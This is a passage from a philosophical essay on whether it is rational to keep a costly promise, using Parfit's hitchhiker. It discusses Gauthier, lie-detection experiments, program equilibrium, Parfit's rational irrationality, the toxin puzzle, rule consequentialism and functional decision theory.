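*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two honest people gain by cooperating. The second term accounts for what honest people lose to cheats, and it grows as honest people become rarer.

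If *u*″ = 2/3, *u*′ = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3), or 2, and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3), or 1. So *p*/*q* must exceed 3, meaning constrained maximisers must cooperate with each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If three people in four are constrained maximisers, a ratio above 7/3 is enough. If only one in four is, the ratio must exceed 5, and if only one in a hundred is, it must exceed 101. Uzan-Milofsky's explanation is that when there are many constrained maximisers, they gain enough from each other to outweigh some exploitation.

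If dispositions were completely hidden, a constrained maximiser would have to treat everyone alike. The ratio of *p* to *q* would then be at most 1. But the first term is always greater than 1, because cheating a cooperator is worth more than cooperating with her. So the condition fails, however many honest people there are.

The ratio *p*/*q* can be translated into an accuracy like the driver's, which is easier to picture. Suppose each person reads the other correctly with probability *a*, independently of how the other reads her. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability *a*², and a constrained maximiser misreads a cheat with probability 1 − *a*. With Gauthier's example figures, *a*²/(1 − *a*) must exceed 3, so *a* must be above about 0.79.

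This calculation leaves out the case in which one constrained maximiser recognises the other but isn't recognised in return, and so is exploited by mistake. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation. Including such mistakes in the example lowers the threshold to 0.75, because they give one agent 1 and the other 0, which averages more than the 1/3 each would get if neither cooperated. That is still demanding compared with the hitchhiker's 0.50025. Here the extra gain from cheating is as large as the gain from cooperating, whereas the hitchhiker's fare is worth very little compared with her life.

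### Who has to be choosing, and who can be left out

Gauthier's comparison treats *r* as fixed while one person chooses a disposition. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, thinks this fits poorly with the rest of the theory. When deciding whether to cooperate, each of Gauthier's agents knows that the others are adjusting to what they expect of her, but when choosing a disposition, she takes everyone else's as given. Franssen likewise argues that the model fits only a single rational person joining a population whose members follow rules without choosing them.

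That is a problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show what a whole society of rational agents would do. It matters less to someone asking whether she should be trustworthy now, because the habits of the population she joined formed before she arrived, and her own choice will hardly change them.

The model also requires that constrained maximisers can exclude cheats from the benefits of cooperation once they recognise them. This is easy between two people, but Uzan-Milofsky points out that it is often impossible in a group. If all the athletes in an Olympic race agree not to take steroids, and one of them suspects a single rival of breaking the agreement, he can't take steroids against that rival alone. He would be breaking the agreement with everyone, and they may suspect him in turn. Likewise, it would be costly to stop a known tax evader from using the roads. If exclusion requires an expensive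 system of enforcement, the threat of it has much the same role as the fear of punishment had for Hobbes, and Gauthier had hoped to do without that.

Gauthier also compares only two dispositions, and Mintoff lists several critics who complained about this. Among people who cooperate with everybody, a constrained maximiser cooperates too, since she expects them to do their part. Someone who cooperates only when it is necessary to get the other person's cooperation would do better, because he could cheat these people without losing anything. So Gauthier's condition shows at most when constrained maximisation beats straightforward maximisation.

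### The skilled mimic

People judge a disposition from someone's manner, tone of voice or record of behaviour, because they can't see it directly. Someone could seem trustworthy in all these ways without being disposed to keep his word, and he would get the benefits both of looking trustworthy and of cheating.

On Gauthier's figures, a mimic does better than a constrained maximiser if he fools constrained maximisers more than 40% of the time. This assumes the same payoffs as before and a population that is again half constrained maximisers, who cooperate with each other 90% of the time and are fooled by ordinary cheats 10% of the time. A constrained maximiser then expects about 0.47 and an ordinary cheat about 0.37. A mimic who fools constrained maximisers with probability *m* expects 1/3 + *m*/3, so a perfect mimic gets 0.67.

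Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at telling sincere people from insincere ones. If they neglect this skill, honesty may start to look irrational, but he thought the neglect would be irrational, not the honesty. Uzan-Milofsky explains his reasoning in terms of the model: as people get better at judging each other, *p* rises while *q* stays the same, so constrained maximisation becomes more worthwhile. She also complains that he says little about whether people have this skill or how it develops.

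The complaint seems right. Mimics have as much reason to practise as their victims do, so we can't assume that *q* will stay the same.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that feelings such as guilt and sympathy show in ways that people can't easily control, so the easiest way to look trustworthy is often to be trustworthy. He still expected a population to settle at some mixture of honest people and cheats who mimic them. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats do well. As cheats become common, checking becomes worthwhile again, and honest people who find each other do better.

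So Gauthier's model doesn't show that everyone has a reason to be trustworthy. A poor liar among careful judges has one, but a gifted liar whom nobody ever catches would need a reason from outside the model.

### How well people read each other

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from lie-detection experiments that involved 24,483 judges. Judges without special equipment or training were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If the driver believed payers and refusers at these rates, the rescue would have to be worth about 7.6 times the payment, slightly more than the 6.75 times required if the driver were 54% accurate with both groups.

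In a second analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differ in their ability to spot lies. The people they judge differ much more in how credible they seem, and some seem credible whether they are lying or not. This counts against Gauthier's advice to improve one's ability to detect others' dispositions, and it suggests that some people are good at mimicking trustworthiness.

But many of these experiments asked people to judge short statements by strangers who had little to lose. The driver wants to know what someone will do later, and he can talk to her first. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested something closer to the driver's situation in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour, and in one version they could promise to cooperate. Each then went off alone to play a prisoner's dilemma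 with each of the other two, and also predicted what they would do.

In the version with promises, about 74% of choices were cooperative and about 76% of predictions were correct, only slightly better than the 74% someone would have scored by predicting cooperation every time. Players whom others expected to cheat did so more than half the time, about twice the overall rate, which is better evidence that the students could predict each other. The published percentages imply that they expected cooperation from roughly 90% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who cheated. If a driver predicted this accurately, it would be better to be a payer when the rescue was worth at least three or four times the fare.

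The record falls short of Gauthier's standard, though. The game paid $3 for cheating a cooperator, $2 each if both cooperated, $1 each if both cheated and nothing for being cheated, which are the payoffs in his example. With 74% cooperators, *p*/*q* would have to exceed about 2.4. Two cooperators would recognise each other about 80% of the time and a cheat would fool a cooperator about 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of only 1.3. So the cheats probably had the better disposition in this game, if only money mattered.

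Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) ran three more studies of the same kind and reanalysed the earlier replications. They confirmed that people can predict each other's choices better than chance after a brief conversation, even when the other person has a reason to deceive them.

Television game shows offer larger stakes. For *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people recordings of a programme in which two players each decide whether to share a prize, and asked them to estimate how likely each player was to share. Their estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to share than for those who didn't. The observers correctly expected players who volunteered a promise to be more likely to share. If drivers took payers 50% of the time and refusers 43% of the time, the rescue would have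 to be worth about seven times the fare for being a payer to be the better policy, which is close to the figure from the lie-detection experiments.

In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder studied what players say on the British show *Golden Balls*, where finalists talk before each secretly chooses to split or steal the jackpot. Players who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split than those who said outright that they would. The researchers' explanation is that people who plan to steal dislike lying, so they prefer words that they can later interpret as true, such as "I want to split" instead of "I will split". This helps explain why Yudkowsky's driver asks follow-up questions, since each one removes a way for the hitchhiker to mislead him without quite lying.

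An informative clue helps honest people only if others act on it. In an earlier study of the same show, van den Assem, van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) found little sign that players were more likely to split with an opponent who could be expected to split. Constrained maximisers would have split more often with such opponents. If most people cooperate or cheat without much regard for whom they face, trustworthy people gain little from being recognised.

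People may nevertheless behave as though others could see through them. Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where cheating earns more. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. She thinks he will cooperate with probability *β*, but that if she decides to cheat, he will notice with probability *α* and cheat too. She expects *βb* − *c* from cooperating and (1 − *α*)*βb* from cheating, so she should cooperate if *αβb* is at least *c*. If the benefit is three times the cost and she thinks he is 70% likely to cooperate, *α* has to be at least about 0.48.

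That is much more transparency than the lie-detection results justify. But her decision depends on how transparent she thinks she is, and people tend to overestimate how easily others can read them. When Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec (1998) had people lie to a small audience, the liars expected about half their listeners to catch them, and only about a quarter did. This mistake could keep many people honest, but someone who knows how hard she is to read doesn't have that reason to be honest.

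### Players who can read each other completely

Computer programs can be transparent in a way that people can't, because one program can take another's full text as input. Moshe Tennenholtz used this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Instead of choosing to cooperate or cheat, each player submits a program that will choose for her, and each program can read both texts before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit this one:

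> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. With the payoffs from Gauthier's example, each player gets 2/3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the other player's program cheats. The most she can then get is 1/3, by cheating too. Neither player can gain by changing her program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once and nobody's reputation is at stake.

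This also resolves a difficulty that Mintoff finds in Gauthier's definition. Suppose that two transparent constrained maximisers meet, and each will cooperate if and only if she expects the other to. Even though each can see this about the other, both may expect cheating, in which case both will cheat and both will have been right. One could redefine a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser, but Mintoff objects that this is circular, since it uses the term it is meant to define. Tennenholtz's program avoids the circularity because it checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own.

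However, the check is so strict that two programs that do the same thing will cheat each other if one has an extra blank line. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with a program that cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs will cooperate rather than get stuck waiting for each other like Mintoff's pair. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S* itself.

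1. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If *S* is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and *S* is true.
3. Anyone who reads the two texts can prove step 2, and so can the programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, *S* is therefore provable, so both programs find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate.

This works even if the programs' texts differ. A program that always cheats gains nothing from it, because nobody can prove that it will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the other does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and all the others copy it.

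Full transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only her own program. Each player still needs some reason to expect the other to use a conditional program.

A follower of CDT can accept all of this, because submitting a conditional program causes the other program to cooperate. The program then acts, and its author has nothing left to decide. The hitchhiker's disposition affects the driver in much the same way in the desert, but when they reach the city she still has to decide whether to pay him.

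## Whether a useful disposition makes the act it leads to rational

The hitchhiker is in the city, standing at the cash machine. The driver brought her because she is someone who pays, so her disposition has already saved her life, and all it can do now is cost her $1,000. One argument for paying anyway goes from the disposition to the act:

1. Given the stakes and the driver's accuracy, she can expect better results from being disposed to pay than from being disposed to refuse.
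2. It is rational to acquire whatever disposition has the best expected results.
3. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
4. So it is rational for her to pay, although keeping the money would now have better results.

"Better" can mean better for her or better for everyone, so both a selfish agent and an impartial one can use the argument.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Gauthier needs it because his inequality compares only how well people can expect to do with different dispositions, and he wants a conclusion about what they should do. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes *Morals by Agreement* as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, and then rational to act on it. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier also argues that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct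 because agents should accept it as their theory. Parfit accepts steps 1 and 2 but thinks step 3 is false.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit tests the inference with a case based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Giving in won't make them safe, because the robber has a motive to kill anyone who could describe his car. The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee.

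Taking the drug was rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber, so it is useful and therefore rational on anybody's view. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, which leaves the behaviour with no further use. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, step 3 still implies that he is acting rationally.

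The drugged man in the robbery can't reason, though, while the hitchhiker at the cash machine can, so a defender of step 3 could restrict it to dispositions that leave the agent's reasoning intact. Parfit has another case that meets this restriction. Two people share a desert island, and each can tell how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, so that threatening him is pointless. Then the man with the bomb forgets about this change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die.

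Becoming someone who ignores threats was a good bet, but dying rather than handing over a coconut looks like a clear mistake. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational, but later revised his principle to avoid that conclusion. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the principle, which can also be applied to the hitchhiker.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that… | The coconut | The coconut, if the disposition once saved his life | The cash machine |
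|---|---|---|---|
| A: acquiring it would make her life go better (judged when she acquired it) | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| B: acquiring it did make her life go better (judged now) | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Pay |
| C: having it now is making her life go better | Hand it over | Hand it over | Keep the money |

Only version C avoids a pointless death in both coconut cases, because it makes the rationality of an act depend on whether the disposition behind it is still useful. The hitchhiker's disposition stopped being useful when she got out of the car. On version C, she has a reason to pay only if she is at the same moment negotiating another agreement with someone who can see what sort of person she is.

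Parfit grants that version B has some appeal for promises. People who have gained from being trustworthy may think they should stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. He sees no such appeal in remaining a threat-ignorer because it was once useful, when doing so would now mean losing one's life. So his examples count heavily against step 3 as a general principle, and somewhat less against a principle limited to promises. But someone who proposes the limited principle has to explain, in terms of outcomes, why keeping promises differs from ignoring threats. If promises seem special because breaking them is unfair to the other person, the explanation comes from ordinary morality.

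On Parfit's view, the hitchhiker who pays acts irrationally, but she need not regret being someone who does. He compares her to Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and who therefore sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate thinks each bout of overwork is irrational because it is worse for her than stopping. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall, so she thinks the irrational acts are worth accepting.

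Parfit thinks the hitchhiker, once at the cash machine, has most reason to keep the money. But if she is able to act on that answer, a driver who predicts well enough would have left her in the desert. She survives only if she doesn't ask what she has most reason to do, can't bring herself to act on Parfit's answer, or has come to believe a different one, which he thinks is false. Parfit accepts this, and writes that in a world where nobody could deceive anyone else, "it might be rational to deceive ourselves about rationality".

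### The toxin puzzle

Step 2 also has a difficulty, because an agent may be unable to acquire a disposition just by seeing that it would be useful. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) illustrates this. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or arranging a penalty for herself if she doesn't drink.

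Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000 to her. Intending to drink and then changing her mind is worth $1,000,000, and never intending to drink is worth nothing. She would gladly drink the toxin if she had to do so to get the million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain her nothing. She can see this before midnight, so she expects not to drink and therefore cannot intend to, just as Parfit's traveller could not decide to pay.

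Kavka concluded that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them. An intention to act has to be based on reasons for the act, much as a belief has to be based on evidence. A man offered $1,000,000 to believe that the moon is made of cheese has a reason to want the belief, but he still can't form it.

The puzzle is hard because three claims each look plausible and can't all be true:

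- She can form the intention simply by thinking clearly about her situation.
- Drinking the toxin would be irrational once the question of the money is settled.
- Someone who thinks clearly can't intend to do what she knows will be irrational.

Kavka denies that clear thinking will give the agent the intention to drink the toxin, while Gauthier thinks that drinking it would not be irrational. Parfit thinks that people can sometimes become disposed to do what they consider irrational. He allows that they may need an indirect method, such as a drug or hypnosis, but the rules of Kavka's puzzle forbid those.

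The hitchhiker's position is harder than the woman's in one way, because a temporary intention isn't enough. The driver asks follow-up questions meant to expose a willingness that will fade. The scanner checks only what the woman intends at midnight, so if she could somehow form the intention and lose it by breakfast, she would get the money and stay well.

### Gauthier on assurances

In his later work, Gauthier used the toxin puzzle's difficulty to argue for keeping one's word. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts Hume's example of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest, removing every later consequence. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. The neighbour is good at spotting insincerity, so he will help only if the farmer's assurance of help in return is sincere.

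1. To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must intend to help and believe that he will.
2. If he thinks that he will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes, and that he acts on his reasons, he can't believe that he will help.
3. So he can give the assurance only if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to help.
4. A way of deliberating that gives him this reason enables him to make the agreement. His life then goes better than it would if he considered, at each moment, only what would be best from then on.

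Gauthier rejects the reply that the farmer is already doing as well as a rational person in his position can. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do the way being weak or clumsy does. The farmer can help his neighbour, and if his theory of reasons stops him from making an agreement that would serve his aims, Gauthier thinks the theory is at fault.

Gauthier's opponent can agree that it would be useful for the farmer to believe he will have a reason to help, and still say that the belief is false. Gauthier replies that a belief is true or false however someone arrived at it, but he sees no such independent standard for actions. He holds that an action is rational because a rational way of deliberating supports it, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible. Its effects include the actions it makes available, such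 as giving a sincere assurance, as well as the actions it selects.

Gauthier doesn't think it is rational to honour every sincere assurance. He imagines promising to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, having forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Because the meeting matters little to the other person, Gauthier thinks it would be rational to break the promise. But if he offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, he thinks he should pay the $100, provided the thing is worth that much to him. He proposes that it is rational to honour an assurance when one expects to do better by honouring it than if one had given no assurance.

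By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because she would have died without the promise. But suppose she learns in the city that another driver was a minute behind and would have taken her for free. She would then have done better not to promise, so by Gauthier's test she may keep the $1,000, even though the first driver did everything he agreed to do.

Gauthier's argument doesn't require the agent to be selfish. He excludes only the case in which everyone's only aim is for the world to go as well as possible, because fully informed people with that aim would have nothing to disagree about. The impartial hitchhiker's case is different, because her driver wants his $1,000 even if a charity could do more good with it. If she would do more good by surviving and paying him than by dying in the desert, paying him is rational by Gauthier's test.

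Parfit makes two objections that bear on this argument. The first is that a belief about rationality can be useful without being true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs could still be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The objection works well against an argument that a belief is true because holding it would be beneficial. It works less well against *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier denies that there is any truth about rational action apart from the ways of deliberating that benefit people. But he would then have to say that tossing a coin would become a rational way to decide if a demon rewarded people for making all their decisions that way.

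Parfit also objects more directly to Gauthier's argument that one can't accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. He replies that the policy doesn't require the actions. In his view, the farmer gets his neighbour's help because he is disposed to return it, and actually returning it is an unwelcome side effect. If the action itself were necessary for the benefit, Parfit says, it couldn't be bad for the agent when the policy is good for her. This seems right if "necessary" means that the action has to cause the benefit, since the payment comes after the rescue. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the order of events but deny that the payment is merely a side effect, which is their main disagreement with Parfit.

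### Resolute choice and sticking to plans

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by thinking about plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted three ways of handling a plan that one will later prefer to abandon. A myopic chooser ignores the problem and abandons the plan when the moment comes. A sophisticated chooser foresees what she will do and picks the best plan she can expect to carry out, which may mean accepting a loss to bind herself in advance. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it is her plan.

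In the desert, a sophisticated chooser might buy the irrevocable bank order. If the bank charged $5,000 for it, she would end up with $994,000 in value after paying the driver. A resolute chooser doesn't need the bank, so she ends up with $999,000. McClennen stressed that in such cases resoluteness benefits the later self as well as the earlier one. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is better off having made and kept a promise than having paid the bank, and much better off than if she had never arrived.

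But in the city she can also keep the money, which is worth $1,000 more to her than paying. Against this, McClennen denied separability, the principle that an agent must choose at each point as she would if her decision problem began there. Someone who cares only about outcomes has a strong reason to accept separability, because the outcomes still open to her are the same whether or not she once made a plan. If making the plan gives her a new preference for sticking to it, then she is doing what she now most wants, and the theory of choice hasn't changed. If it doesn't, McClennen has shown that resolute people do better, which Parfit would accept, but McClennen still has to show why she should be resolute at the cash machine.

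Michael Bratman defended a more modest form of loyalty to plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started from the fact that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with themselves. Someone who reopened every decision whenever she could would get little done, so she does better to treat most questions as settled once she has made a plan. This is a causal benefit that any consequentialist can welcome, and it explains much ordinary promise-keeping. Ann drives Ben to the airport partly because she decided to last week and has no reason to think about it again. But this benefit doesn't give the hitchhiker a reason to pay, because she can see immediately that reconsidering would save her $1,000.

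In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman asked when someone should keep to a plan even after reconsidering it. One of his examples is a pianist who has dinner and wine with a friend each night before playing in a club. Before dinner he plans to stop at one glass, because a second would spoil his playing, but during dinner the second glass seems worth it. Bratman thinks he should refuse it, because at the end of the night he would be glad he had kept to his plan and would regret it if he hadn't.

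By this test, the woman in the toxin puzzle shouldn't drink. If she throws the vial away, she will have her money and her health and nothing to regret. The selfish hitchhiker won't regret keeping her $1,000 either, so Bratman's test gives her no reason to pay. Gauthier's test depends on whether she is better off than if she had never made the promise, while Bratman's depends on how she will later feel about the choice she still has. So Bratman's view is easier to accept for someone who thinks only the future can matter to a choice, though one can still ask why the pianist should give tomorrow's regret more weight than what he wants tonight. Bratman answers that an agent who makes plans cares about how she will see them once they are over. But if the hitchhiker follows his view and the driver reads her correctly, the driver will leave her in the desert.

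### Rules and rule worship

Moral philosophers have had much the same argument about rule consequentialism. It judges an act by the best rule, so it can require someone to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. Inferring that an act is right because the best rule requires it closely resembles inferring that an act is rational because the best disposition leads to it.

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. A batter in baseball can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole, though he can propose changing the rules. Rawls thought promising works similarly. The practice allows various excuses for breaking a promise, but if it allowed people to break one whenever that would be best on the whole, making promises would be pointless. So someone who offers that as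 an excuse has misunderstood what a promise is.

That account explains well why the excuse won't satisfy the other person, but it explains less about why the promisor should care. The batter can't take a fourth strike, but the hitchhiker can keep the $1,000 even though she understands what a promise is. She needs a reason to follow the practice's rule when breaking it would do more good and wouldn't damage the practice.

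J. J. C. Smart made this objection in 1956 and accused rule utilitarians of rule worship. He argued that if the point of a rule is to produce good results, it makes no sense to follow it when one knows that breaking it would produce better ones. In 1965, David Lyons raised a related problem. If breaking a rule would sometimes produce better results than following it, adding an exception for those occasions would improve the rule. He argued that after enough such additions, the rule would permit and forbid exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism.

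Brad Hooker answered both objections in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his theory, the best rules are roughly those that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted them, counting the burden of teaching them. Rules with endless exceptions would be hard to learn, and people couldn't rely on others who followed them, so Lyons's improvements would often make a rule worse. The hitchhiker has the same problem, because the driver couldn't rely on someone whose rule was to pay unless it would be better not to. Hooker also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, so on his view no one has to keep a minor promise when breaking it would prevent a disaster.

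Hooker answers the charge of rule worship by saying that his theory doesn't rest on a commitment to producing as much good as possible. He supports it mainly on the grounds that it fits people's considered moral beliefs better than rival theories do, so a rule consequentialist doesn't contradict herself when she passes up a better result. This is a strong defence of rule consequentialism as a moral theory, but it doesn't help the agent we are concerned with here, who does want to produce as much good as possible. If she follows a rule when breaking it would do more good, she needs some further reason to care about rules.

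Hooker's rules also differ from the hitchhiker's disposition in whose acceptance counts. Hooker judges a rule by what would happen if nearly everybody accepted it, which may be very different from what happens when one person accepts it and most people don't. The driver responds only to the hitchhiker's own disposition, so the rescue is an actual effect of that disposition.

### Judging the disposition and the act separately

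If step 3 fails, a consequentialist can still recommend being trustworthy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes judging acts, dispositions, rules and anything else directly by their expected effects. He calls the causal version of this Global CDT. It implies that the right act in a prisoner's dilemma is to cheat, assuming the other person would use the money poorly. It can also imply that one should be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person one is or if one's opportunities depend on one's past behaviour. He says the same of the hitchhiker, who should be the sort of person who pays, even though keeping the money is the right act.

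MacAskill doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational. He thinks the disposition is rational but the act it leads to is irrational. Parfit says something close to this about his own cases, so they disagree mostly about the phrase.

He also distinguishes what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates first, but players do better by following advice about openings and the relative value of their pieces than by thinking about checkmate on every move. Similarly, someone who keeps promises and sticks up for her friends without calculating the consequences may do more good than someone who calculates every time. This is a sensible account of how a consequentialist can keep everyday promises, and it needs no new theory of rational choice.

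The account is less helpful to an agent who does stop to calculate. At the cash machine, Global CDT gives her two verdicts, that she should be someone who pays and that she should not pay. These don't contradict each other, because one is about her disposition and the other is about her act, but she can't satisfy both, and the proposal doesn't rank them. If she follows the verdict about the act when deciding what to do, she isn't someone who pays.

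CDT recommends a disposition for what having it will cause, so its recommendation also depends on when the agent would adopt the disposition. In the desert, becoming someone who pays will cause the driver to take her. Once she is in the city, the best disposition to have from then on is one that lets her keep the money, which is the result Parfit got from version C. If the driver had studied her and made his forecast a week before she first thought about any of this, changing her disposition in the desert would be too late to affect his forecast. Global CDT would then give her no reason to become someone who pays, even though he would rescue only people who were already disposed to pay.

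### Changing what the agent wants

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests changing the agent's preferences rather than the theory of choice. He illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each gets five years in prison if both confess, and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the woman cares only about her own sentence, she does better by confessing, whatever her clone does.

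Now suppose she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, and so wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a follower of CDT with these preferences has good reason to choose it. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. He thinks evolution may have solved the problem this way in people, by giving them concern for others and a sense of pride.

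The hitchhiker needs to care about keeping her word. Like a strong enough sense of guilt, caring about this would get her to pay without a false belief about rationality or an irrational act. This fits the experiments where many students kept costly promises to strangers. It also avoids the conflict that MacAskill's proposal leaves at the cash machine, because she wants to pay when she gets there.

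Concern for others would not be enough for the impartial hitchhiker, who already cares about everyone and would therefore rather give the $1,000 to sick children than to the driver. Schwarz's remedy would have to make her care more about keeping her own promises than impartiality allows. She would then sometimes keep a promise when breaking it would do more good, which by her original standard would be a drawback, like Kate's overwork. The change could still be worth making, since it would save her life and let her go on to do good.

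The strength of the new preference also matters. If acting honourably were worth $1,500 to her, she would pay a fare of $1,000 but not one of $2,000, and a driver who wanted $2,000 and could predict her well enough would leave her behind. If she makes the preference strong enough for any fare she might need to promise, she may later keep some promises even when keeping them harms her far more than making them helped her.

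Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Caring about other people, or about keeping her word, gives her no reason to leave $1,000 in a box when the predictor neither gains from it nor asked for a promise. He thinks this hardly matters, because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. He may be right about Newcomb's problem, but his proposal is advice for someone designing an agent, or for an agent who can still change what she wants. If a hitchhiker reaches the city without a sense of honour, perhaps because the driver misread her, Schwarz will advise her to keep the money, as any other causal decision theorist would.

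## How functional decision theory reaches the decision to keep the promise

Parfit sees the payment at the cash machine as an unwelcome side effect of being trustworthy. Functional decision theory (FDT) connects the payment to the rescue through the driver's prediction. In the desert, he worked out how the agent would decide once she reached the city. If he did this well, his prediction and her decision are answers to the same question, and Yudkowsky and Soares think she should choose with both in mind.

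Someone who follows CDT asks which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure that takes in her beliefs and aims and returns an act, and she asks which output would be best. Usually the output affects the world only through her own act, so both questions have the same answer. The answers can differ when someone else runs the same procedure or has predicted what it will return.

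The woman who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her clone is a simple example. Schwarz got her to stay silent by making her care about the clone's prison sentence. An FDT agent would stay silent even if she cared only about her own prison time. She and the clone reason in the same way, so they make the same choice, and she gets five years if both confess but one year if both stay silent.

### Two calculators

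Suppose two calculators are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Anyone who sees one show 7,336 can be almost sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. They may differ in design, but they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on the function they share. If the sum had a different answer, both calculators would show that answer instead.

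This dependence can hold without a shared causal history. Most calculators on Earth share some history, but one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also show 7,336. Causal dependence is a special case of this broader relation. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator shows, her note also depends on the sum, through a chain of causes.

Mere correlation is different. Suppose the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator instead of the pink one in Paris, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

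The driver's forecast can depend on the hitchhiker's decision procedure even if he has no copy of her mind. In Yudkowsky's account, the output of her procedure in the city determines both whether she pays and what she knows in the desert about whether she will pay. She can't keep that knowledge from showing on her face. A driver who is right 99% of the time, like a calculator that occasionally gets a digit wrong, makes errors that weaken this dependence but don't remove it.

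The driver's accuracy has to come from a forecast that depends on how this passenger decides. If he chose passengers by their boots, because travellers with good boots usually pay their debts, he might often be right, but his forecast wouldn't depend on her decision. She would then be in much the same position as the smoker in the smoking lesion problem.

### Predictors and lesions

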